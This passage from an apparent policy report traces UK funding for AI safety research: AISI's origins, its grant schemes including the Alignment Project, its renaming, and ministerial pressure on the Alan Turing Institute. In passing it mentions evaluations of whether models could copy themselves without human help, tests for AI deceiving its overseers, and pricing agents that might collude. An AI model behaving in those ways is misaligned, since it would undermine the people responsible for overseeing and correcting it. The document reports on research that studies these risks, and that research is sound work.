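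That answers the criticism that the money was badly spent, but not the complaint about balance. UKRI funded 12 doctoral centres and nine hubs, and could have devoted one of them to the safety of advanced AI without giving up much of the rest. Some of its applicant-led grants may have supported such work, but nobody set money aside for it in these programmes. RAi UK's more recent plans suggest a similar balance. In its 2025 report, Ramchurn wrote that it would focus on "greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges".

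## From late 2023: the AI Safety Institute and its grants to outside researchers

The government's main response to the risks of advanced AI was to build its own team of researchers. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. That was about three times the budget of TAS or of RAi UK. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

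### From taskforce to institute

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of DSIT's about 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). They came from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and from AI safety non-profits. Yarin Gal joined as research director and kept his post at Oxford. The taskforce also worked with outside testers, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

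On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), as the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth stayed as chair. AISI began with a narrower remit than the taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with DSIT's policy officials.

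The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI would test advanced systems, carry out and support basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its early tests would cover four subjects:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons
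- harm to society, including manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge

The government put both safety and security within AISI's scope at the start, 15 months before ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute.

AISI evaluates AI models and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It is not a regulator, and it does not certify systems as safe or decide whether a company may release one. It evaluated 16 models in its first year (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

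### Why the work went inside a department

The government's founding paper does not discuss UKRI as an alternative home, but it gives several reasons for doing the work inside government.

National security is the most persuasive reason for testing models inside government. To find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult and which information is dangerous. The government can't share that knowledge with a panel of academics. The Taskforce's advisers included the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

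Access to models is a related reason. The leading companies had promised Sunak that the taskforce could examine their systems closely. They would probably have been less willing to offer the same access to dozens of university groups, each with its own students and publication plans.

The government also wanted testing to be independent of commercial pressure. Hogarth warned that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". This is a good argument for using a public body, but not for choosing a department over UKRI, which has no commercial stake in the results either.

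The taskforce could also move faster than a research council. UKRI commits most of its budget well in advance, and a council would normally have issued a call, waited for proposals and then waited for universities to hire people. The taskforce recruited directly. It still had to follow ordinary government rules. DSIT's permanent secretary was responsible for its spending, the Treasury's controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament for what it did.

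Most of these reasons apply better to testing than to research. Nobody needs secret information to study why a training method sometimes gives a model the wrong goal, and universities are well suited to such work. The government partly accepted this, saying that AISI would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not pursue, and that its tests for social harms would build on existing programmes, including BRAID and RAi UK.

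AISI therefore needed a way to pay outside researchers. In early 2024 it had never run a grant scheme, while UKRI ran hundreds of competitions and already had the reviewers, contracts and payment systems.

### The Systemic Safety Grants

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety". The government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, lists UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute as partners. Shahar Avin, on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI.

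Research on systemic AI safety aims to protect society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI in use, whereas research on model safety aims to make the models themselves safer. If many hospitals used the same language model to summarise patients' notes, a model safety researcher might test how often it left out an allergy. A systemic safety researcher might ask what the hospitals would do if the model failed in all of them at once, or whether doctors would still notice its mistakes after relying on it for a year. DSIT gave the example of fake images, which a project could tackle through the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them.

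On the day of the announcement, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) invited interest in about 20 exploratory awards, with larger bids to follow. The grants opened almost five months later. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the new Labour government, elected in July, had kept the scheme.

Applications opened on 15 October 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced £4 million for a first phase, with up to £200,000 per project, and the rest of the £8.5 million for later phases. By then DSIT listed EPSRC and Innovate UK as its partners and no longer mentioned the Turing, which later won one of the grants. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, presented the scheme as a way to build public trust and so speed up AI adoption.

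Each project lead had to work for a British organisation, which could be a university, business, charity or part of government. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Grant-holders owned their intellectual property but normally had to release any software under an open source licence.

### Who made each decision

AISI and UKRI divided the work as follows.

| Stage | Who was responsible | Outcome |
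|---|---|---|
| Subject and budget | AISI and DSIT ministers | Up to £8.5 million for systemic AI safety |
| Peer review and shortlisting | EPSRC and Innovate UK, with more than 150 outside reviewers | Over 300 applications reduced to 82 |
| Expert assessment | A panel chaired by Siân John of the cybersecurity company NCC Group | Recommendations to AISI |
| Final selection | AISI | 20 projects |
| Payment | UKRI, on its standard terms | Up to £200,000 per project |
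| Monitoring | AISI and EPSRC | Regular contact with grant-holders |

The figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, which announced the winners in 2025. Fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded, compared with 22% across UKRI in 2023-24.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) said in its guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), that it might use "partial randomisation" to choose the shortlist. Funders that do this usually draw lots among proposals of similar quality, because reviewers can't rank these as reliably as they can tell a good proposal from a bad one. AISI may not have used a lottery, since its later account of the selection doesn't mention one.

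The main difference from an ordinary research council grant was that AISI made the final selection, in line with the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. In an EPSRC competition, the funding decision follows from the panel's ranking. AISI, by contrast, could pass over a highly rated proposal because it already had a similar one, or because another would be more useful to government. It did not give the panel's ranking when it announced the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

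The scheme still came close to satisfying the Haldane principle, since experts assessed the proposals before the winners were chosen. But the body that chose them was part of a government department that some of the research could have embarrassed. EPSRC applicants have less reason to worry about this.

AISI also followed the research more closely than a research council usually would. Grant-holders had to present unfinished work at regular meetings, and officials hoped that government would quickly adopt new tools.

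### The 20 projects

Universities led 17 of the projects, including three led by Oxford. The Turing, Newton's Tree (a health technology company) and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) led the others. Six projects have "agents" or "agentic" in their titles. AI agents are systems that take actions on someone's behalf as well as answering questions.

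Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford set out to study agents that operate a computer. These agents may send emails, move money between bank accounts and book travel, so an attacker who misleads one can do serious damage. The team planned to define safe behaviour for these agents, develop ways to test it, and work towards certifying agents and defending them from attack.

Another Oxford project paired the roboticist Nick Hawes with the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang is known for the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Two very different careers may be on a par. Software that scores each option and recommends the higher one will not identify such a choice as hard. Hawes and Chang wanted to build a system that recognises hard choices and helps people structure them around their own priorities. The University of Oxford's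 *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* presents the list of awards as a national strategy, though it consists of 20 small grants.

Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Turing worked on AI-generated disinformation during security incidents. After an attack, a false claim about the attacker's identity can spread before the police have confirmed anything. The project aimed to reduce the risk of public disorder.

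Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham proposed a system for investigating AI failures and learning from them. Aviation has long had such a system, in which investigators publish their findings and other airlines can correct the same fault. AI has no equally established system, so one hospital or bank may repeat another's mistake.

Several teams studied how agents interact. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at Edinburgh used competitive and cooperative games, and Yali Du at King's College London studied cooperation between generative agents. One concern is collusion. For example, if rival shops let agents set their prices, the agents might learn to keep prices high even if nobody told them to.

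Much of the list would have suited RAi UK or BRAID. It includes work on AI in judicial decisions, the privacy of smart glasses and other wearable devices, and training about AI risks for trade union members. This is perhaps unsurprising, since systemic safety is largely about how people and institutions use AI. But it means AISI's first grants did little to fill the gap in research on misalignment.

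A grant of £200,000 would probably support a small team for the planned 12 months, which is enough for a pilot study or a first set of tests. AISI wanted the projects to identify good subjects for larger grants in a second phase and to give researchers a shared understanding of the field. It did not make published findings its main measure of success.

### The remaining £4.5 million

The second phase does not seem to have taken place. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page from mid-2025 describes the scheme as closed to applications, with 20 projects under way, and mentions no further phase.

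AISI may have moved the remaining £4.5 million into its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, which had a similar budget of £5 million and the same £200,000 limit. This is a guess based on timing and size, and AISI could equally have paid for it from elsewhere in its budget. Either way, the 20 Systemic Safety Grants, at no more than £200,000 each, come to at most £4 million, a much safer figure than the £8.5 million Donelan announced.

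The loss of the second phase matters out of proportion to the sum involved, because exploratory grants are useful mainly if somebody follows up the best results. Without larger awards, a team that found a serious weakness in, say, hospital software would have had to start again with another funder.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after it changed its name. The fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security and safety. Its subjects included misuse, cyberattacks, the protection of critical systems, and controls that let people monitor AI systems acting on their own and intervene if necessary. According to Raywood's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, officials would prioritise research that would not happen without the grant.

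Researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, whereas the Systemic Safety Grants had required a British lead. Much of the expertise in AI safety is in the United States, so it makes sense to accept applicants from there when a fund's aim is to answer specific technical questions. UKRI would find this harder to justify, because part of its purpose is to support research in Britain.

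UKRI had no evident role in the fund. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, lists the fund as an AISI scheme run on behalf of DSIT. Applications went through a government website, starting with a short expression of interest that AISI aimed to assess within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks developing a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI. A decision was due within another four weeks.

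At EPSRC, applicants write a full proposal alone and then answer reviewers' criticisms. The Challenge Fund's method lets applicants correct a misunderstanding before it ruins the proposal, and spares most unsuccessful applicants from writing a full one. It also gives AISI's staff considerable influence over what researchers propose.

The full £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects, depending on their size. AISI's grants page does not give the number of awards.

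### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger and deals directly with alignment, which UKRI's programmes had mostly left out. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control as they become more capable. AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

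Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the maximum was five times the limit in AISI's earlier schemes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, since experiments on large models can cost more than a university group can afford. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. Private investors could also back start-ups working on alignment.

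In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the new total, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced. The backers now fall into four groups:

- Government bodies: AISI and its Canadian and Australian counterparts.
- Research funders: UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).
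- Technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS.
- Philanthropic and private funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures, the Safe AI Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

By August 2026 the project had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The total may include cloud credits as well as cash.

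The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Only one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, so most were rejected on the basis of short expressions of interest. About 60% of the shortlisted projects won funding.

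The winning projects come from fields including mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematical study of how systems learn from data). AISI gave three examples.

LawZero, a non-profit, is developing a system called "Scientist AI". One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checking part to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. The system also tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.

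Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know more than the person in charge and may want something different. An advanced AI system could present a similar problem, but its designers can decide what it remembers. The project will examine whether making a system forget information could help people control how it behaves.

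At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The team's method should reach different solutions with known probabilities. If this works at a realistic scale, developers may be able to steer training away from solutions that perform well but are misaligned.

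LawZero's award raises a possible conflict of interest, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. There may be no problem, since the advisers guide the project's direction and separate reviewers assessed the proposals. But AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the connection.

UKRI has been a named backer since the launch, when Charlotte Deane, the executive chair of EPSRC, said that coordination with AISI would make Britain's AI research effort more coherent. Neither of the government's two funding announcements gives a figure for UKRI's contribution, and the money does not all pass through a single pot. In Canada, for example, Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that a CIFAR research programme was paying for two of its projects as part of the coalition. UKRI may have paid for particular projects in the same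 way, or its contribution may have been small. The £27 million is not a measure of UKRI spending, or even of British public spending.

In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had hoped for the next round had to seek other funding, as they had with the Systemic Safety Grants.

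| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Funding | £4 million in phase one | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Largest normal award | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Awards | 20 | Not stated | More than 60 |
| Where the lead could be | UK | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| UKRI's part | Ran the assessment and paid the grants | None evident | Named backer, sum not stated |

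### Speed, expertise and independence

AISI's direct schemes, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, accepted applications on the day they launched, while applicants for the Systemic Safety Grants had to wait almost five months after launch. The election took place during that wait, so UKRI may not have caused much of the delay.

The two programmes planned to take about the same time to reach decisions after their deadlines. The Systemic Safety Grants allowed about nine weeks, even with 150 outside reviewers. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and promised decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks later. The government announced the winners in February 2026, though successful teams may have heard earlier. UKRI's peer review can evidently be quick when the grants are small and the sponsor wants fast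 results.

The Alignment Project's schedule also allowed one week for assessing the expressions of interest. If AISI kept to it, its staff had to sort more than 800 ideas in that time and reject most of them, which would have left little time to appreciate an unfamiliar approach.

Fast grants can also be awkward for universities. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects funded by AISI itself last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. AISI wanted work to begin within two weeks of signing the agreement. Applicants asked how they could recruit anyone in that time. Hiring a postdoctoral researcher often takes several months. AISI preferred short projects that began in the autumn, probably because government budgets run to the end of March.

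Grantees were normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on their progress. A large university can cover its costs for a few weeks while it waits, but the delay may be a serious obstacle for a small non-profit.

AISI has a stronger case on technical expertise. It employs more than 100 technical staff, who learn from their testing which methods fail on current models. A researcher who has spent months trying to break a model's safeguards is likely to recognise a useful proposal about safeguards. EPSRC, by contrast, depends on a small pool of outside reviewers.

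AISI's experts also have a settled view of which problems matter. A scientist who thinks that AISI's tests are misleading, or that its priorities are wrong, has to ask AISI to fund the research that would show it. AISI reduces the risk of bias by keeping research sponsors off the panel that assesses full applications, but by then the sponsors have already helped to shape the proposals. The risk is lower in a field with several funders, because one may support a good idea that another rejects.

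OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, help to pay for the Alignment Project's research, and AISI needs their cooperation to examine those models. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. None of this shows that a company has influenced an award, and researchers probably have more freedom with money that comes through AISI than with a contract from OpenAI. But these ties make it harder to regard AISI as the neutral third party that Hogarth originally argued should do the testing.

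Ministers have more power over AISI than over a research council. They can change its priorities without going through UKRI's board, and the Haldane duty does not cover its spending. There is no evidence that a minister chose or blocked any project in the three schemes. The greater risk is probably that a minister who lost interest in a whole subject, such as AI and employment, could leave it out of the next call without any panel having a chance to object.

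The Systemic Safety Grants offered some protection against this, because UKRI's outside reviewers drew up the shortlist and AISI could choose only from it. AISI still made the final decision, and on the planned timetable the review added very little delay. AISI did not use this arrangement for the Challenge Fund or the Alignment Project.

In November 2024 AISI's leaders, Ilott and Leung, welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, calling it a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later AISI was still part of a government department.

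## 2025: ministers put security and growth first

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the Systemic Safety Grants, but its own AI plan focused mainly on growth. Within days of the election, ministers commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA. DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. It made 50 recommendations, and ministers agreed to 47 in full.

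### What the Action Plan asked for

Clifford advised ministers to be "on the side of innovators" and argued that investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noticed a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Clifford still valued safety, but largely because it would help people adopt AI. Good testing could give buyers confidence, for example, and poor regulation could keep useful tools out of hospitals.

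Eight of the recommendations come under regulation, safety and assurance. Five of these deal with copyright and regulators, and one with the Alan Turing Institute. The other two would fund safety research or testing. Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding AISI's research. He also wanted it to invest "significantly" in assurance tools, partly by enlarging the Systemic Safety Grants, and to build its own tools for checking that AI systems work as claimed.

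He asked UKRI for 40 more Turing AI Fellowships: 15 for specialists in other fields who wanted deep technical skills in AI, and 25 to keep up the number of existing fellows as their awards ended. He also asked for researchers who create valuable datasets to get more credit in the Research Excellence Framework, the assessment behind universities' block grants. Neither request was specifically about safety. The plan therefore reinforced a division of work that had begun in 2023, in which AISI dealt with the risks of advanced AI and the research councils supported the field as a whole.

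### What the government delivered

A year later, in a progress update also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), DSIT reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The trade association techUK welcomed the update in a response titled *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action* (2026). The count is the government's own and treats large commitments, such as building a supercomputer, the same as small ones, such as a recommendation that ministers "consider" the potential of the Alan Turing Institute.

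The table compares four recommendations with the promises in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) and with what followed.

| Recommendation | Promise in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 more Turing AI Fellowships | Expand UKRI's AI fellowships by 2026-27 | UKRI named 20 fellows in October 2026 |
| Continue to expand AISI | Settle its budget at Spending Reviews and give it a basis in law | £240 million, but no basis in law |
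| Invest in assurance tools and enlarge the Systemic Safety Grants | Seek to prioritise extra money for the grants and support assurance | An £11 million assurance fund, but no evident second phase of grants |
| Consider the potential of the Alan Turing Institute | Work with the institute and UKRI | A new focus on defence and security |

The £240 million for AISI came from the 2025 Spending Review. DSIT presented it as funding to expand the institute's work, but did not say in the update how many years it covered. Over four years, it would be £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI had for 2025-26. Over three years, it would be £80 million a year, a modest increase.

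AISI had grown by then. A new government recruitment team, whose members had worked at companies such as Google DeepMind, had helped it hire more technical staff. DSIT also reported ten papers at NeurIPS (a leading machine learning conference) and a study of AI-driven persuasion in the journal *Science*.

The promise to enlarge the Systemic Safety Grants fared worse, and the update does not mention the grants. DSIT had said only that it would "seek to prioritise" the money, so it did not strictly break its word. The update also leaves out the plan to give AISI a basis in law.

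In October 2026 UKRI announced 20 fellows, half the number Clifford wanted. They will work on subjects including personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety.

### From safety to security

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

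AISI gained a team to study the criminal misuse of AI, working with the Home Office. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, it would also work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The government said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which the government promised to concentrate on understanding the most serious risks. Bias was one of the four subjects AISI chose for its early tests in 2023, but freedom of speech was not, which made it an odd thing to exclude. The government therefore removed at least bias from AISI's remit, and may have mentioned freedom of speech mainly to make a political point.

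The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying he was "deeply concerned". Other experts thought ministers were turning from safety to national security. A biased system can do serious harm without an attacker, for example by wrongly refusing people benefits, and a security institute may not treat such harm as part of its job.

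Kyle answered that AISI's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also insisted the focus had been on security from the start. This is partly true, since AISI had planned from the beginning to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. But Kyle's assurance was hard to reconcile with his department's announcement that AISI would no longer cover one subject.

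AISI's later grants suggest that the critics were right about bias but too pessimistic about safety. The Challenge Fund covered security and safety, and the much larger Alignment Project followed. AISI also went ahead with Systemic Safety Grants on subjects such as AI in judicial decisions. In January 2026 DSIT still described "societal resilience" as part of AISI's work.

When ministers narrowed AISI's remit, UKRI became the more natural public funder for research on bias. RAi UK and BRAID already supported such work, but ministers did not announce any extra money for UKRI at the time.

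### Smaller funds for security and assurance

Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, shortly before AISI was renamed. The government provided an initial £8.22 million. Ministers also wanted industry to invest, so that sum is not a reliable measure of LASR's present size. LASR is a partnership between government security bodies, universities and companies, and is separate from UKRI's programmes. It studies how hostile states and criminals might use AI, and how to protect AI systems from them. In February 2025 the government named it as one of AISI's partners.

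DSIT's main new fund for assurance was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In January 2026 DSIT said the first round would open that spring, so the fund had made no awards in the year after Clifford's plan. DSIT closed in July 2026, a few months after the planned opening.

DSIT also considered using the fund to pilot assurance tools alongside new AI products in its AI Adoption Hubs, which would let developers test the tools in real workplaces. However, a good assurance tool will sometimes show that a product is not ready, and officials who want faster adoption may not count that as a success.

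The £11 million fund is small compared with the government's spending on growth. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, has up to £500 million, about 45 times as much. The fund is also much smaller than AISI's budget. It could pay for 55 projects at £200,000 each, the limit for the Systemic Safety Grants. That would be useful to a young industry, but is hard to describe as the significant investment that Clifford had recommended.

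DSIT's update gives no cost for two related initiatives. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, was to have a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also starting a research programme on secure computing systems for AI. Regulators had two funds, of £3.6 million and £8.9 million, that could help them build expertise in AI.

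### The Alan Turing Institute before the minister's letter

David Cameron's government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and it added AI to its remit in 2017. The institute is a charity with its own trustees and is not part of UKRI or a government department. But most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. Its core grant from EPSRC is £100 million over five years.

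The institute was in difficulty well before Kyle intervened. In April 2024 EPSRC published a review of the institute's first five years by a panel of independent experts. According to Research Live's *Reforms needed at The Alan Turing Institute, finds review* (2024), the panel concluded that the institute needed to reform to keep its current level of funding. The panel also found "a clear need" for changes to the institute's governance and leadership. In its response, EPSRC (2024) emphasised the more positive findings, including the value of having a national institute.

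The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, adopted a strategy called Turing 2.0, which would concentrate on fewer problems in health, the environment, and defence and security. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would continue only 22 of its 104 projects. The institute also told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

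### Kyle's letter and the response

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. Ministers broadly use the last term to mean technology that Britain can develop or control itself. Kyle also wanted an executive team whose background suited the new focus. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, noted that the shift would narrow the Turing 2.0 strategy. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes a further demand that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support this focus.

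Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but said its reliance on public funding made value for money imperative. He made several separate points about that funding:

- The institute should continue to receive what it needed to carry out its reforms.
- Defence and national security bodies would maintain their research funding for three years.
- The government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026.
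- The reforms should make the institute less dependent on government money from 2026-27.

The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. Staff later alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding. The institute, a charity that gets most of its income from the government, would have understood the letter as a warning about future funding, although Kyle did not threaten to cancel the existing grant in the passages that journalists quoted.

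Gurr at first told staff in a letter that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. (The magazine gives the institute's grant as £100 million a year, which is five times the correct figure.) On 15 August he and Innes confirmed that the institute would "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

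Staff took concerns about the institute's governance and culture to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that Innes announced on 4 September she would step down, saying it was the "right time for new leadership". By the next day the commission had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Opening a case is not a finding of wrongdoing.

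Staff had sent an earlier anonymous complaint to UKRI. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reported that an independent investigation had found no concerns. UKRI did not carry out that investigation. The science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that UKRI had passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team and later received the response to an independent review. He explained, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), that an independent organisation should deal with complaints about itself. The government was relying on the institute's independence in a staff dispute while pressing it to change its research and managers.

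In October 2025 the institute launched a new programme covering health and the environment as well as defence and national security (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*), so Gurr had kept some of the breadth he wanted. Computer Weekly linked Kyle's letter to the loss of 78 projects. However, Girolami had announced a cut of about that size in April, three months before the letter. Kyle changed the direction of the reforms but probably did not cause most of the closures.

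### UKRI's review and the position in late 2026

In April 2026, UKRI reported that an independent midterm review of the institute had found evidence of scientific excellence, but had judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted clearer priorities, better governance, and a framework for measuring value for money that the institute would agree with EPSRC.

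Another recommendation, to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, may matter most for the quality of the research. An institute that does more work for defence customers will probably publish less of its work, so fewer outsiders will be able to spot mistakes. Outside advisers could partly make up for that.

UKRI asked the institute to produce a plan with its incoming chief executive by September 2026, and promised an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This was better than April's verdict, though it described only progress towards value for money.

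In October 2026 the institute advertised a permanent post in its fundamental research directorate, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, with a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. It evidently still wants to do basic research, but now connects some of that work to the government's interest in sovereign technology.

### Priority-setting or a breach of the Haldane principle?

Kyle probably did not breach the Haldane principle as the law defines it. The legal duty concerns how ministers fund and direct the research councils, but he was writing to the chair of a charity. He asked for work on broad subjects, a kind of priority ministers may set, and did not choose individual projects in the published extracts.

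He also had a reasonable case on the merits. Taxpayers provide most of the institute's money, and EPSRC's own experts had called for reform more than a year earlier. If a national institute does much the same research as universities, its separate grant is hard to justify. Innes and Gurr accepted part of this argument. In a passage quoted by The Stack, they said the institute should do work that industry or individual universities could not or would not do. Defence research involving secret information is a good example.

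But Kyle went further than setting a priority when he asked for different executives. Choosing a charity's managers is the job of its trustees and chief executive. The trustees could have refused, but his comments about future funding made refusing risky. Innes may have had other reasons to leave, as many of her staff had lost confidence in her, so it is difficult to say how much the letter contributed to her departure.

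Kyle's approach also avoided competition. He asked one institution to change how it used its resources, and nobody had to show that its defence research would be better than what other universities, such as Lancaster or Southampton, could offer. A minister who wants more research on AI and defence can instead give EPSRC money for a targeted call, and experts can then compare proposals from every university. The Haldane principle exists largely to protect that kind of comparison, though its legal wording doesn't cover his request.

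The informal route also made scrutiny harder. If Kyle had used his power to direct UKRI, DSIT's undertaking would have required him to consult UKRI first. His letter to a charity required no such consultation, and the public learned of it through a report in Politico.

The independent panel in UKRI's review recommended much the same focus as Kyle, but its conclusion is weaker support for his decision than it would have been if the review had come first. In September 2025, before UKRI commissioned the review, Vallance told Parliament in another answer on Parallel Parliament that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to "deliver on" Kyle's vision. The review assessed, among other things, how well the institute served national needs, and ministers had already said what they thought those needs were. The panel may well have agreed with Kyle because of the evidence.

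On balance, the change of focus was legitimate, but Kyle gave the institute's trustees too little freedom to disagree with it. The Haldane principle offers limited protection here because the institute would struggle to replace a core grant of about £20 million a year, whereas a university department that loses one EPSRC grant can apply elsewhere.

The new mission will probably favour some kinds of AI safety research over others. Babuta, Janjeva and Stockwell's study of disinformation after security incidents fits it easily. Burr's tool to help developers justify ethical claims about their systems fits less well, unless the institute can show that the armed forces or security services need it.

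## The 2025 Spending Review: what UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI contains

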